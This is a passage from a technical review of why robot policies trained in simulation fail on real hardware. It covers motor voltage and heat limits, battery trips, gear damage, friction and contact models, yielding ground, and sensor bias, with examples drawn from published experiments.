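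In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 36.5 kg four-legged robot, BlackPanther2, that reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill. Outdoors it peaked at 11.65 m/s and ran 100 meters in 11.67 seconds. They believe this is a world record for a four-legged robot.

At such speeds, even the straight sloping line allows too much. The controller of this type of motor splits the voltage into two components at right angles to each other. One, $v_q$, drives the current that produces torque. Simplified models often set the other, $v_d$, to zero. For a motor running steadily, Tao and colleagues instead use

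$$v_d = -N\omega L\,i, \qquad v_q = R\,i + N\omega\psi, \qquad \sqrt{v_d^2 + v_q^2} \le V_{\text{available}},$$

where $\omega$ is the motor's speed, $i$ the torque-producing current, $N$ the number of pairs of magnetic poles, $L$ and $R$ the inductance and resistance of the windings, and $\psi$ the magnetic flux of the rotor. The size of $v_d$ grows with both speed and current. It uses up part of the available voltage without producing torque, so the limit tightens most when a motor works hard at high speed, as it does in a sprint.

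In a test simulator, the policy trained with this model reached 12.4 m/s. A policy trained with the straight line reached 11.7 m/s, and one trained with fixed bounds reached 11.0 m/s and pitched and rolled more. The policies trained with looser motor limits were slower because they relied on torque that they did not get in the test. Tao and colleagues ran this comparison only in simulation, under motor limits that presumably came from their own model, which would favor the policy trained with it. The outdoor run is better evidence for the model. The robot's top speed was only 6% below the simulated one, and its hardest-working motors had torques and speeds close to those in simulation.

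### Hard landings and shared batteries

A simulator can have the correct limit for every motor and still leave out the battery and electronics that supply them all. Wang and colleagues trained a single policy to perform flips, handsprings, breakdancing and martial arts on a G1. It succeeded in 91% of 157 attempts at 24 motions on the real robot. Most failures came during hard landings, when the robot's protection systems reacted to excessive current or power, or to low battery voltage. The same motions had run reliably in the training simulator and in a second one.

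When a robot lands, its knees bend while their motors push the other way. Torque and speed then have opposite signs, so the mechanical power $P = \tau\dot q$ is negative and the motors feed energy back into the robot's electrical system. In a hard landing, this happens within a fraction of a second. If the robot then pushes up hard to regain its balance, it draws a large current and the battery's voltage sags.

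A drop in battery voltage reduces the torque available at high speed, even if it doesn't trigger a protective shutdown, because the sloping part of the torque limit depends on voltage. If the slope in the G1 example comes entirely from the voltage limit, a 10% drop in voltage would lower the speed at which the knee has no torque left from 22.7 to 20.4 rad/s. The available torque would fall from 37 to about 6 N·m at 20 rad/s but would not change at 10 rad/s, so the loss would not show up in a slow walk.

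Wang and colleagues tested the policy on the robot as they added three changes to its training, one after another. They rated the results as follows.

| Motions | Original policy | With motor limits | With wider randomization as well | With a braking penalty as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Unstable | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Breakdancing | Unstable | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| Acrobatics | Failed consistently | Unstable | Failed mainly through power protection | Stable |

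The wider randomization included rougher ground, bouncier contacts and more varied starting movements. It made breakdancing stable, but none of its settings represented the power supply, and in acrobatics the power trips remained. The braking penalty did not represent the power supply either. It made landings that brake hard expensive, by subtracting

$$10\left(\frac{P_{\text{brake}} - 150}{500}\right)^2$$

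from the reward at each step for each knee that brakes with more than 150 W. A knee braking at 1,000 W costs about 29 points, while perfect imitation of the target motion earns only 5. The policy therefore learns to land more softly.

The immediate cause of these failures is better documented than most, because a protection system trips when the robot crosses a specific limit. But the paper does not report how many trips of each type occurred or how many attempts each rating in the comparison is based on.

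A power limit can also slow a robot down without stopping it. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained running policies for Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. After they fitted the simulator's joint friction and sloping torque limits to recordings from the robot, Spot's sustained top speed rose from 3.7 to 5.2 m/s. But with both the policies trained before the fitting and those trained after it, the knees had trouble producing enough torque as the legs swung, so each swing took longer than in simulation.

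Miller and colleagues attribute this to limits on Spot's power distribution, which their simulator left out. They did not test this explanation separately by, for example, changing the power supply. If the joints share a limited power supply, the torque available at one knee depends on how much power the other eleven motors are drawing. Separate limits for each joint cannot reproduce that dependence, and they failed for the same reason on the hydraulic robot whose cylinders shared a pump. The policy trained after the fitting was steadier despite the slow swings, so the missing effect reduced Spot's performance somewhat but did not prevent it from running.

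### Motors that overheat after minutes of work

The heat from a motor's windings grows with the square of its torque, so doubling the torque produces four times the heat. This heat builds up over time, so a motor may handle a torque easily for a second but overheat if it holds that torque for ten minutes.

*FALCON* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained humanoids to carry loads, pull carts and open doors. The training applied forces to the simulated hands that were small enough for the joints to stay within their torque limits. The real robot's motors still overheated quickly, especially in the wrists, making it difficult to carry more than 2 kg per arm. In a simulator with torque limits but no heat, the same policy carried more than 3 kg per arm while walking at 1 m/s. If the load accounted for all the torque at the wrist, going from 2 to 3 kg would multiply the heating by 2.25.

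The training varied friction, masses, controller gains and delays of up to 20 ms, but no combination of these makes a simulated motor heat up. The researchers had less trouble with overheating when the robots pulled carts, which took up to 100 N but only in brief bursts. This is consistent with a limit that depends on how long the motor works. They base the 2 kg limit on their experience with the robot and don't give a number of trials, but the G1 that shut down while carrying boxes in *HLO-AMP* had a similar problem.

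A more thorough study, *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026), timed how long a Unitree Go2 could walk with 5 kg on its back. The baseline policy had trained with payloads of 0 to 5 kg, so this load was at the top of its training range. At a commanded speed of 1 m/s, the robot shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 km because a motor had overheated. The Go2 stops when any one of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C.

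The researchers built a thermal model of the robot. In simplified form, the temperature $T$ of a single motor follows

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = k\,\tau^2\,\big[1 + \alpha\,(T - 25)\big] + P_{\text{other}} - g\,(T - T_{\text{air}}).$$

The heat capacity $C$ is the energy needed to warm the motor by one degree. The constant $k$ converts squared torque into heat, and $\alpha$ increases that heat as the motor warms, because hot copper has more resistance. $P_{\text{other}}$ is heat from friction and from electronics that run even when the robot is idle. The last term is the heat lost to the air, and $g$ sets how easily it escapes.

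The full model has one such equation for each motor and another for the robot's body, with extra terms for heat that flows between them, such as from a calf motor to the thigh motor beside it. Ségas and colleagues fitted the model's 22 constants to measurements of electrical power and temperature from two recordings of more than four hours each. They then tested it on 21 other recordings, including some from a second robot and ten that ended in thermal shutdown. The predicted motor temperatures had an average error below 1 °C.

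Adding this model to a simulator would not be enough to teach a policy to keep the motors cool. Each motor's fitted heat capacity is 421 joules per degree, so an extra 10 W for 20 seconds adds 200 joules and warms the motor by about half a degree. If the extra 10 W continues until the temperature settles, the motor ends up about 20 degrees hotter. Training episodes last seconds, so a reward based on the current temperature is nearly the same for a gait that will overheat the robot as for one that won't.

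Ségas and colleagues therefore based the reward on the temperature that each motor would eventually reach. When temperatures stop changing, heating and cooling balance, which turns the thirteen equations into a linear system:

$$A(\bar u, v)\,T_{\text{final}} = b(\bar u, \bar a, v, T_{\text{air}}).$$

Here $\bar u$ and $\bar a$ are the joints' squared torques and speeds, averaged over about a second, and $v$ is the walking speed. A computer solves the system in microseconds. If the policy changes its gait, the predicted final temperatures change within one gait cycle, long before the actual temperatures would. The reward penalizes mainly the hottest joints. The policy receives no temperature readings in training or on the robot.

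With the same 5 kg load, the new policy walked for 174 minutes and covered 10.0 km before the battery ran out. Its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown threshold, even though the room was 4 °C warmer than in the baseline's test. The robot stood more upright, which reduces knee torque, and drew 142 W, compared with 244 W for the baseline. Without a load, on a factory circuit with stairs and ramps, the baseline overheated after 25 laps, while the new policy completed 47.

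Each result comes from one run, but the differences are large and the thermal model predicts them. However, the comparison with the baseline may overstate the need for the thermal reward. In simulation with a 5 kg load, the baseline's hottest motor was heading for 131 °C. A stronger penalty on squared torque brought this down to 80 °C, and the thermal reward brought it down to 72 °C. The simpler penalty thus achieved most of the improvement, but Ségas and colleagues did not include it in the endurance tests. The thermal reward also made the policy follow speed commands 18 to 19% less accurately on stairs in simulation.

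Another approach is to give the policy the motor temperatures as input. Qian and colleagues did this with a smaller robot, the Unitree A1, according to Ségas and colleagues. They started training episodes near the temperature limit so that heat would matter within seconds. The robot carried 3 kg for 27 minutes instead of 7. However, it tended to adopt cautious postures even when its motors were cool, which hindered it on slopes and stairs.

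### Broken gears, worn joints and stretched cables

Motors cool when a robot rests, but mechanical damage is permanent, and simulators usually don't model it. Before Kang and colleagues' hopper could flip repeatedly, an earlier policy completed one flip, then broke the sun gear (the central gear of a planetary gearbox) in an ankle motor when it landed the second. The simulator didn't allow for that gear breaking, however hard the landing.

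That policy had trained with a penalty on hard foot impacts, but the penalty did not protect the gear. Two motors move the ankle through a closed linkage, which can direct much of an impact into one motor. The researchers added a penalty on the load that each impact places on the joints. They also ended a training episode with 50% probability whenever this load exceeded a critical value, so the policy could lose the rest of its reward after a landing hard enough to break the real robot.

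The new policy landed on one corner of the foot and rolled onto the rest, which spread the impact over a longer time. The estimated peak torque on the gear fell from about 21 to 17 N·m, and the robot completed eight flips without breaking. One broken gear is not enough to establish the exact load such a gear can survive, especially as earlier tests may have weakened it. The researchers also had to estimate the torque from the motor's effort and acceleration, because they could not measure the contact forces. The change in landing is still a convincing explanation for the improvement, since it reduced the load on the part that had failed.

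Gradual wear is harder to study because nothing marks when it starts to matter. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) trained a four-fingered, 16-joint Allegro Hand to turn a cube to a series of target orientations. They randomized the simulator partly because wear changes a robot from day to day, and they repeated their real tests on different days. In three sets of ten attempts, their best policy reached an average of 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 targets in a row.

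Handa and colleagues conclude that their policies were mostly robust to changes between days. The data rule out a collapse, but single attempts with this policy ranged from 1 to 112 successes, which is too wide a spread to rule out a moderate decline. Temperature and lighting may also have differed between the days, so the results do not show the effect of wear alone.

The researchers also smoothed the policy's commands by averaging each new one with the previous joint target. They gave the new command a weight of 0.15 at the end of training but 0.1 on the real hand, partly to keep the hardware from breaking and the motor cables from burning. At 30 commands a second, the lower weight lengthens the average lag from about 0.19 to 0.30 seconds. This moved the hand away from its training conditions, but the policy performed best with the heavier smoothing.

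Some robot hands and many surgical instruments have a further source of error, because their motors sit away from the joints and pull on them through cables, often called tendons. A cable that bends around a guide rubs against it. If $\theta$ is the total angle of the bends and $\mu$ the friction coefficient, the tension the motor needs to pull the cable in is

$$T_{\text{motor}} = T_{\text{joint}}\,e^{\mu\theta}.$$

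The cable slides back only when the tension at the motor falls to $T_{\text{joint}}\,e^{-\mu\theta}$. With a friction coefficient of 0.15, bends totaling 180 degrees and a tension of 10 N at the joint, the motor must pull with 16 N to move the joint one way and relax to 6.2 N before the joint moves back. Between these values, the motor turns and stretches or slackens the cable while the joint stays still. The same motor position can therefore correspond to different joint angles, depending on the direction of the last movement, an effect called hysteresis.

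A simulator that attaches the motor directly to the joint can vary the joint's friction but can't model the cable's stretch. The friction also changes with posture if bending the wrist or the instrument's shaft adds to $\theta$. Over time the cable may lengthen permanently and go slack, which produces something like backlash. A cable bundle hanging outside an arm adds another force, which depends on the arm's posture and on how earlier movements have twisted the bundle. These effects follow from textbook mechanics, and the numbers here are illustrative. They explain how a tendon-driven robot could leave its training range, but they don't show how often trained policies have failed for this reason.

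### Why a value fixed for seconds cannot represent hours of drift

Simulators usually hold masses and friction fixed for a whole episode, and the same approach can work for some slow changes. Miller and colleagues trained Spot's policies in episodes of at most 20 seconds. A joint hardly wears in that time, so a worn joint can be simulated as one with a different amount of friction or free play. One simulated robot can therefore represent a new machine, and another the same machine months later. ANYmal's policies kept working for more than three months as the robot changed, which is encouraging.

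A fixed setting leaves out the policy's own influence on the drift. Let $\xi$ be a slowly changing quantity, such as the temperature of a motor. On the real robot and in training, it follows

$$\left(\frac{d\xi}{dt}\right)_{\text{real}} = f(\xi, s, a), \qquad \left(\frac{d\xi}{dt}\right)_{\text{training}} = 0,$$

where $s$ is the robot's state and $a$ the policy's action. In training, no action can make the motor hotter, so the policy has no reason to prefer a cooler gait.

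The copper in a motor's windings has about 22% more resistance at 80 °C than at 25 °C. The torque available near top speed is then about 18% lower, according to the ideal-motor formula. An engineer could include this loss in the randomization range for motor strength, and the policy might learn to walk well with weak motors. But it could still heat the real motors until they shut down, and it might heat them faster if it learned to make up for weakness by commanding more torque.

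Longer episodes alone would not solve this. A policy that acts 50 times a second would make 57,000 decisions during the Go2's 19-minute walk. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice that Wang and colleagues also made, a reward 1,000 decisions (20 seconds) away counts for 0.004% of its full value, and a shutdown after 19 minutes counts for practically nothing. Ségas and colleagues, who predict temperatures, and Kang and colleagues, who cut episodes short, both avoid this problem by penalizing the policy within seconds for damage or overheating that would stop the real robot later.

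## What goes wrong when real contact and friction differ in kind from the simulator's?

Even with perfect motors, a robot moves only by pushing against something. Where a foot meets the ground or a finger meets an object, the surfaces deform, stick together and interlock on a microscopic scale. In *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain that simulating these processes directly is intractable for something as large as a robot. Simulators therefore reproduce only the two main results, that bodies don't pass through each other and that sliding surfaces lose energy.

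### How a simulator computes contact

Because most robot simulators treat bodies as rigid, they reduce the area where two of them touch to one or a few points. At every time step, the simulator finds these points and calculates the forces there. The normal force $f_n$ pushes the bodies apart, and the friction force $f_t$ acts along the surface. If $d$ is the gap between the bodies, the textbook rules are

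$$d \ge 0,\qquad f_n \ge 0,\qquad d\,f_n = 0,\qquad |f_t| \le \mu f_n.$$

The bodies cannot overlap, and they push on each other only while they touch. Friction prevents sliding as long as the force needed is no more than $\mu f_n$, where $f_n$ is the normal force. Beyond that limit the surfaces slide, and friction stays at $\mu f_n$. The friction coefficient $\mu$ is the only number in these rules that describes the materials.

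Solving the contact and friction rules exactly is slow when there are many contacts, because the force at one point affects whether the others slip. Simulators therefore use approximations. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) compares them for robot hands. Bullet and PhysX replace the friction limit, which should be the same in every direction, with a polygonal one. For example, if a simulator limits friction separately along two perpendicular axes, a diagonal push can meet 41% more friction than it should. MuJoCo has a round limit but lets sliding surfaces push on each other across a gap of about $\mu v\,\Delta t$, where $v$ is the sliding speed and $\Delta t$ is the time step. With $\mu = 1$ and a 5 ms step, a foot sliding at 0.5 m/s would float 2.5 mm above the floor.

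MuJoCo also makes contacts slightly soft, so that the calculation has a single answer. Bodies under load then overlap by a distance that depends on a stiffness someone chose. The softness affects friction too. In the equations of Beker and colleagues, a contact that should stick creeps at a speed of

$$v_{\text{creep}} = R\,\Delta t\,f_t,$$

where $R$ sets the softness. With $R = 0.02$ per kilogram and a 5 ms step, a 0.5 kg object between two gripper pads would sink by about 2.5 mm in ten seconds, and squeezing harder would not stop it. Bullet has a different weakness. It may return an unfinished solution when it reaches its maximum number of iterations, according to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021).

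These errors usually matter less for walking than for grasping. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, compared several contact models on a simulated four-legged robot. On flat ground the choice of model hardly affected the robot's speed, and differences appeared only on rough, slippery terrain. A walking robot makes a few brief contacts with ground that doesn't move, while a hand holds a light object through many lasting contacts that are all close to slipping. In an older test that Abuelsamen describes, Erez and colleagues closed a simulated hand around a capsule and looked for the largest time step at which the capsule stayed in the hand. The answers from four simulators differed by a factor of 500. (Erez's group had written MuJoCo, which tolerated the largest steps, and the test used only simple shapes.)

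### A grip that holds until it slips

An exact solution would still lack any effect that the rules leave out. For example, many surfaces have less friction once they start to slide. Suppose a gripper squeezes a 0.5 kg object between two pads with a force of 4 N, and the friction coefficient is 0.8 while the surfaces stick and 0.5 while they slide. The pads can supply up to $2 \times 0.8 \times 4 = 6.4$ N of friction, more than the 4.9 N weight, so the object stays in place.

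The arm then jerks upward, accelerating at 4 m/s² for 0.05 seconds. Moving the object with the arm takes 6.9 N, so the object starts to slip. Friction drops to $2 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 4.0$ N, which is less than the object's weight, so the object keeps sliding after the jerk ends.

| Surface | Before the jerk | After the jerk begins |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, coefficient always 0.5 | Slides out | Already lost |
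| Simulated, coefficient always 0.8 | Holds | Slips about 2 mm, then holds again |
| Real, 0.8 sticking and 0.5 sliding | Holds | Slides off a 2 cm pad in under 0.1 seconds |

No single friction coefficient $\mu$ can reproduce the last row. With squeezing force $N$, mass $m$ and gravity $g$, the object stays at rest only if $2\mu N \ge mg$, but it keeps sliding after a slip only if $2\mu N < mg$. Drawing $\mu$ at random from 0.5 to 0.8 gives some simulated worlds in which the object slides out immediately and others in which every slip stops by itself, but none in which the object is held at rest and then keeps sliding once it slips.

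This need not cause a failure. A policy that always squeezes with more than 5 N, as needed in simulated worlds with a friction coefficient of 0.5, would also hold the real object. Training on a wide friction range can therefore protect against an effect that the simulator leaves out, though the firmer grip might be too much for a fragile object. A policy that estimates friction as it goes and loosens its grip to match is at greater risk, because the real surface behaves like one with a coefficient of 0.8 until it slips.

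Engineers can add the effect to a simulator. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Contact Model for Robust Locomotion of Legged Robots*, used

$$|f_t| = f_n\left[\mu_k \tanh\!\left(\frac{v}{v_1}\right) + \sqrt{2e}\,(\mu_s - \mu_k)\,\frac{v}{v_2}\,e^{-(v/v_2)^2}\right],$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_k$ are the sticking and sliding coefficients and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two low reference speeds. As the sliding speed $v$ rises from zero, friction climbs steeply to about $\mu_s f_n$ and then falls toward $\mu_k f_n$. The formula has its own flaw, since it gives no friction at zero speed, so a surface under a sideways load always creeps a little.

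Rigid contact points also leave out the flattening of a soft pad. If a pad presses evenly with force $N$ on a disk of radius $r$, and the friction coefficient is $\mu$, friction can resist a twist of up to $\tfrac{2}{3}\mu N r$. With a squeeze of 20 N, a coefficient of 0.8 and a radius of 1 cm, two pads together resist up to 0.21 N·m. Holding a 0.2 kg rod level from a point 5 cm from its center takes 0.10 N·m, so the real gripper can do it. Two single contact points facing each other resist no twist about the line between them, whatever $\mu$ is, so the simulated rod would swing down. Simulators reduce this error by using several points per surface or adding a separate twisting-friction setting.

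### The gripper pads with a friction coefficient of 100

Training can also exploit a contact setting that is wrong. OmniReset, a 2026 method for training robot arms to assemble parts, gave the pads of a simulated Robotiq gripper a friction coefficient of 100. Under the basic friction formula, pads with that coefficient can resist a sideways force of up to 100 times the grip force before the part slips. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), which builds on OmniReset, identifies this value as a significant source of the gap between simulation and reality.

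| Friction coefficient | Smallest squeeze that holds a 0.2 kg part | Largest angle at which a pad can press on a surface without slipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 N | 27° |
| 1 | 0.98 N | 45° |
| 2 | 0.49 N | 63° |
| 100 | 0.01 N | 89° |

With a friction coefficient of 100, a squeeze equal to the weight of one gram holds the part, even if the pads press almost parallel to its surface. The researchers saw parts stay frozen between the pads in physically implausible grasps.

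The reward in *A Balanced Data Diet* did not discourage such grasps. The policy earned 100 points for a finished assembly and lost small amounts for large or abrupt commands, fast joint movements and certain terminal failures. An awkward pinch on a corner earned as much as a secure grasp if the part ended up in place. A policy that still moves clumsily is more likely to find an awkward pinch than a secure grasp, so training can settle on grasps that work only in this simulator.

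Randomizing the parts' friction would not have helped. The simulator used the larger of the two coefficients whenever two surfaces touched, so with the pads set to 100, varying a part's friction from 0.3 to 1 would not have changed any grasp.

The researchers wanted lower pad friction, but the first policies they trained from scratch at low friction learned nothing. They then trained a rod-insertion policy with friction coefficients of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, keeping everything else the same. Training was stable only at 2, so they used that value for all their later policies.

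Correcting a wrong value is normally enough, but here the friction coefficient was only partly corrected. Rubbery pads on metal or plastic usually have a coefficient of around 1 or less, so 2 is probably still too high. Training may have needed the extra friction to replace the grip that real pads get by molding themselves to a part, but the researchers didn't test this. They also kept the coefficient constant throughout each run, so a policy might still be able to start with high friction and learn to cope as it falls.

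There is good evidence that policies exploited the setting, since the implausible grasps were visible and the mechanism is simple. It is less clear how many real failures this caused, because the paper has no real-robot comparison of policies trained at 100 and at 2.

### Insertion after the friction was lowered

The policies trained at 2 were tested on a real UR5e arm, with no training on real data. Using images from two cameras, the arm had to pick up a part from a random position on a board and assemble it.

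| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real successes on the first insertion attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a gear on its shaft, meshing with two others | 96% | 47 of 50 (94%) | 38 |
| Insert a 16 mm rod into a hole | 93% | 30 of 49 (61%) | 14 |
| Screw a nut onto a bolt | 89% | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 6 |

All three tasks used the same arm, gripper, cameras and pad friction, so a general fault in any of them would not by itself explain why success fell by 2 percentage points for the gear and 52 for the nut. Threading a nut requires a long series of precise contacts, so contact errors have more chances to matter. It also requires more accurate vision, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of contact errors from those of vision errors. More than half of the successes with the rod and two-thirds of those with the nut came only after a failed first attempt, so the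 policies could often recover from a bad contact by trying again.

Contact appears to be part of the problem, because the researchers found that policies which grasped a part cleanly and inserted it directly worked better on the real arm than policies that exploited the simulator's contacts. In one early failure, though, the arm kept dropping the nut onto the bolt and flipping it over, and the researchers suspected the reward rather than contact. The reward had accepted only one side of the nut as the top, although both sides are the same. After they removed this requirement and adjusted how far each command moved the gripper, the policy completed the task.

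Solvers let simulated bodies overlap slightly, which is a particular concern in insertion. If simulated contacts have a stiffness of 100 N per millimeter, a 20 N push makes the bodies overlap by 0.2 mm. A rod with 0.1 mm of clearance could then slide into a hole at an angle that would jam a real rod, and training would reward the push. To counter this, NVIDIA's code for its assembly benchmarks reduces the reward as the overlap approaches a millimeter, according to Abuelsamen. This discourages deep overlaps, but even 0.1 mm can be too much for a tight fit.

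### Slippery floors and boards

Friction can also be much lower on the real surface than in training. The legged robot in *Beyond Domain Randomization* that failed every trial on an oiled plastic sheet is the clearest hardware example. A leg that pushes along its own length slips if its foot is too far from the point below the hip. For a hip 30 cm above the ground, the limit is roughly

$$x_{\max} = \mu \times 30 \text{ cm}.$$

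At a friction coefficient of 0.5, the foot can be 15 cm ahead of or behind the hip without slipping, but at 0.1 it can be only 3 cm away. Training only at coefficients of 0.5 or higher does not push a policy to learn such short steps, whereas including lower values would.

A wider range is less certain to be enough on oil, because a film of oil resists more strongly the faster a foot slides, and its resistance isn't simply proportional to the load. Lee and colleagues' friction formula doesn't describe this either, since it has friction falling with speed. We can't tell from the trials whether the robot fell because friction was low or because friction followed a different rule. Low friction is the simpler explanation, since it could account for the falls on its own.

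The assembly experiment also used a slippery surface, a polished acrylic board. The low friction hampered policies that turned a part by pressing it against the board. The researchers covered the board with tape, changing the real surface to suit the policies. The tape also removed reflections that interfered with the wrist camera, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from friction.

### Ground that gives way

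No friction coefficient can make a simulated floor sink like sand, because it limits only the sideways force. Sand pushes back harder as the foot goes deeper. Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GM-Loco*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with a granular model that adds up the force over the sole:

$$F = \int_{\text{sole}} \alpha\,|z|\,dS.$$

Here $z$ is the depth of each small patch of the sole and $dS$ is its area. The coefficient $\alpha$ depends on the sand and on the patch's angle and direction of motion. Suppose the sand resists with 1 N per square centimeter of sole for each centimeter of depth. A 35 kg robot standing on one foot of 150 cm² would sink 2.3 cm. Pushing off with a force of twice its weight would drive the foot down to 4.6 cm, and the sand would not return the energy. Faster running needs harder pushes, so sand should disturb a running robot more than a walking one.

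Researchers have trained robots on simulated sand since at least 2023, when Choi and colleagues built a model that covered ground from soft sand to firm soil. Popular Science's *This Korean robodog proves running on sand isn't just for 'Baywatch'* reported that their four-legged robot, RaiBo, ran along a beach at about 3 m/s with its feet submerged in sand. Choi said the work had shown that experience with deforming ground is essential. The run on its own shows that such training can succeed, but not how a policy trained on a rigid floor would have done.

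Kamohara and colleagues made that comparison by training one policy on rigid ground and another, by the same method, on their granular model. They first tested both policies in a separate, more detailed simulation of granular material, with 100 attempts on each surface at commanded speeds of 1.0 to 2.5 m/s. They then tested both on the real robot at five speeds from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s.

| Surface | Rigid-trained, in simulation | Rigid-trained, on the real robot | Granular-trained |
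|---|---|---|---|
| Granular basalt | 98% succeeded | Failed at all five speeds | 100% in simulation; worked at all real speeds |
| Dry sand | 0% succeeded | Walked well up to 1.0 m/s, poorly at 1.5 m/s, not at all above that | 100% in simulation; worked at all real speeds |

The real results on sand fit the idea that faster movement makes yielding ground more difficult. The two policies differed in the contact model, so these results are good evidence that the missing effect caused the failures, although the paper doesn't give the number of real trials at each speed.

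The basalt results are harder to interpret. The rigid-trained policy handled basalt easily in simulation but could not handle it on the real robot. The researchers explain that the real basalt was rougher and less uniform than the sand, so the robot had to cope with slipping and uneven ground at once. Ordinary training can include rigid bumps, so some of this failure may have come from terrain shapes outside the training range. The difference between the simulated and real results also means that the detailed simulation missed something important about the real surface.

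Adding a simple model of soft ground to the simulator may not be enough. In the detailed simulation, policies trained on two simpler granular models completed every circular walk on flat and rough poppy seed. On a 30 cm deep layer of loose material, they succeeded in 3% and 8% of attempts, while the policy trained on the fuller model succeeded in 85%. Both simpler models approximated the sideways forces with rules of thumb. Randomizing these models' settings improved the policies, but they still did worse than the policy trained on the fuller model.

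Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MILD*, reached a similar conclusion with a two-legged EngineAI SA01 robot. They divided each simulated foot into small elements that could sink by different amounts, because the force under a large sole is uneven. With the resulting policy, the robot completed ten forward-and-backward walks at 1.2 m/s on each of seven surfaces, including sand, grass, rubber and three foams, without a failure. With policies trained on rigid ground or simpler soft-ground models, the robot didn't lift its feet high enough on one of the foams and either reached its joint limits or lost balance, though the paper doesn't report how often.

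The model in *MILD* describes grains that compact under a foot, but foam springs back. The policy still worked on foam, so training didn't need to reproduce the real material exactly. Luo and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the wider variety of contacts their model produced, but they consider randomizing the settings of an ordinary spring-and-damper contact fundamentally limited as a way to imitate real yielding ground.

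Some policies trained only on rigid ground still work on soft surfaces. Lee and colleagues' soft-contact study cites a four-legged robot from 2020 that crossed mud and snow after training on rough but rigid terrain. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Faster, Cheaper Way to Teach a Humanoid Robot to Walk* describes a humanoid controller that worked on surfaces not included in its training, but gives no success rates. A four-legged robot has more feet to catch itself with, and learning to recover from rigid bumps probably also helps when a foot sinks. But training with random pushes and varied friction doesn't always prepare a robot for soft ground. The humanoids that fell on a gym mat in Cha and colleagues' experiment had trained with both.

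A more realistic ground model can also introduce new errors. In *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026), replacing rigid contact with simulated lunar soil changed the robot's gait and raised its joint torques. The soil model occasionally produced wildly varying forces that could send the robot flying or sliding at speed. A policy in training could learn to exploit these forces.

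## What goes wrong when sensors report things the simulator never produced?

A policy can fail even with exactly the motors and surfaces it trained on if its measurements of them are wrong. A simulator has exact values for every position, so engineers usually add random noise to its readings. *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) describes a typical scheme for a four-legged robot. At each step, the simulator shifted every joint angle reading by a random amount of up to 0.05 radians and every joint speed reading by up to 0.5 rad/s. The researchers wanted this noise to cover, among other things, moments when the robot's software failed to update a speed reading, but a reading that isn't updated stays frozen instead of jittering.

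Aljalbout and colleagues write that real sensor errors often depend on the robot's state and correlate over time, whereas many simulators add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of a fixed size. For example, a depth camera measures the distance to each point in its view. Its error grows with distance and changes with the surface, and it tends to miss measurements at the edges of objects.

### Averaging removes noise but not bias

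Suppose a sensor measures a robot's sideways speed $v_t$ at step $t$ as

$$\hat v_t = v_t + b + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $b$ is a constant bias and $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random error at each step, with a typical size of $\sigma$. If a policy averages $n$ readings, the typical error of the average is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ m/s and 50 readings a second, averaging for one second reduces the noise to 0.014 m/s, but a bias of 0.1 m/s does not shrink however long the policy averages.

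The robot's movement averages errors in the same way. If a policy steps in place by holding the measured speed at zero, the real speed is $-b - \varepsilon_t$. Over a minute, noise alone typically moves the robot $0.1 \times 0.02 \times \sqrt{3000} \approx 0.11$ m, because most of the errors cancel, while a bias of the same size moves it 6 m. In training with only the noise, the policy would have seemed to stay in place.

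*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) reports this drift on a four-legged Laikago robot. Accelerometer errors accumulated into a bias in the robot's estimated velocity, so it wandered when told to step in place. The researchers canceled the drift by adding an offset to the estimate. When they added a larger offset to the sideways velocity, the robot moved the other way at a matching speed, as the formula predicts.

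Engineers can include bias in training by drawing an error once per episode and holding it fixed. This helps most when the policy has a second source of information. Suppose the robot can also estimate its speed from its legs, with no bias but three times as much noise. If training includes only the noise, the best weighted average gives the first sensor 90% of the weight, and a bias of 0.1 m/s shifts the result by 0.09 m/s. If training also gives the first sensor a random bias, typically 0.1 m/s, its best weight after a second of averaging falls to 15%. The same bias then shifts the result by only 0.015 m/s. Without a second source, the policy can't detect the bias, and training can only teach it to tolerate the effects.

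### The sensors OpenAI withheld from its robot hand

Engineers can also avoid a sensor's errors by not giving its readings to the policy. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) did this at OpenAI with a five-fingered Shadow Hand that had to turn a block to a series of target orientations. The hand had touch sensors in its fingertips and magnetic sensors in its joints, but the policy received readings from neither.

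Each touch sensor measured the pressure of a fluid in a small balloon. The pressure rose when the fingertip pressed harder, but it also depended on the temperature, the atmospheric pressure and the shape of the contact. A simulator can easily determine whether a fingertip touches the block, but the researchers thought the real sensor's readings would be hard to model. The joint sensors were noisy and hard to calibrate. The hand's fast low-level controllers still used them, but the policy did not need the joint angles because it commanded changes relative to the current ones.

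The policy instead received the positions of the fingertips from 16 cameras that tracked small lights on the fingers. Each light blinked its own code, which helps prevent the system from confusing two fingers. The system still lost track of lights occasionally, and the researchers simulated this in two ways. The simulator froze fingertip readings for a second at random, with a probability of 0.2 per second. It also attached an invisible box to the back of each fingernail, and whenever another finger or the block touched the box, the policy kept receiving the fingertip's last available position. These dropouts therefore depended on how the hand moved, as real ones do.

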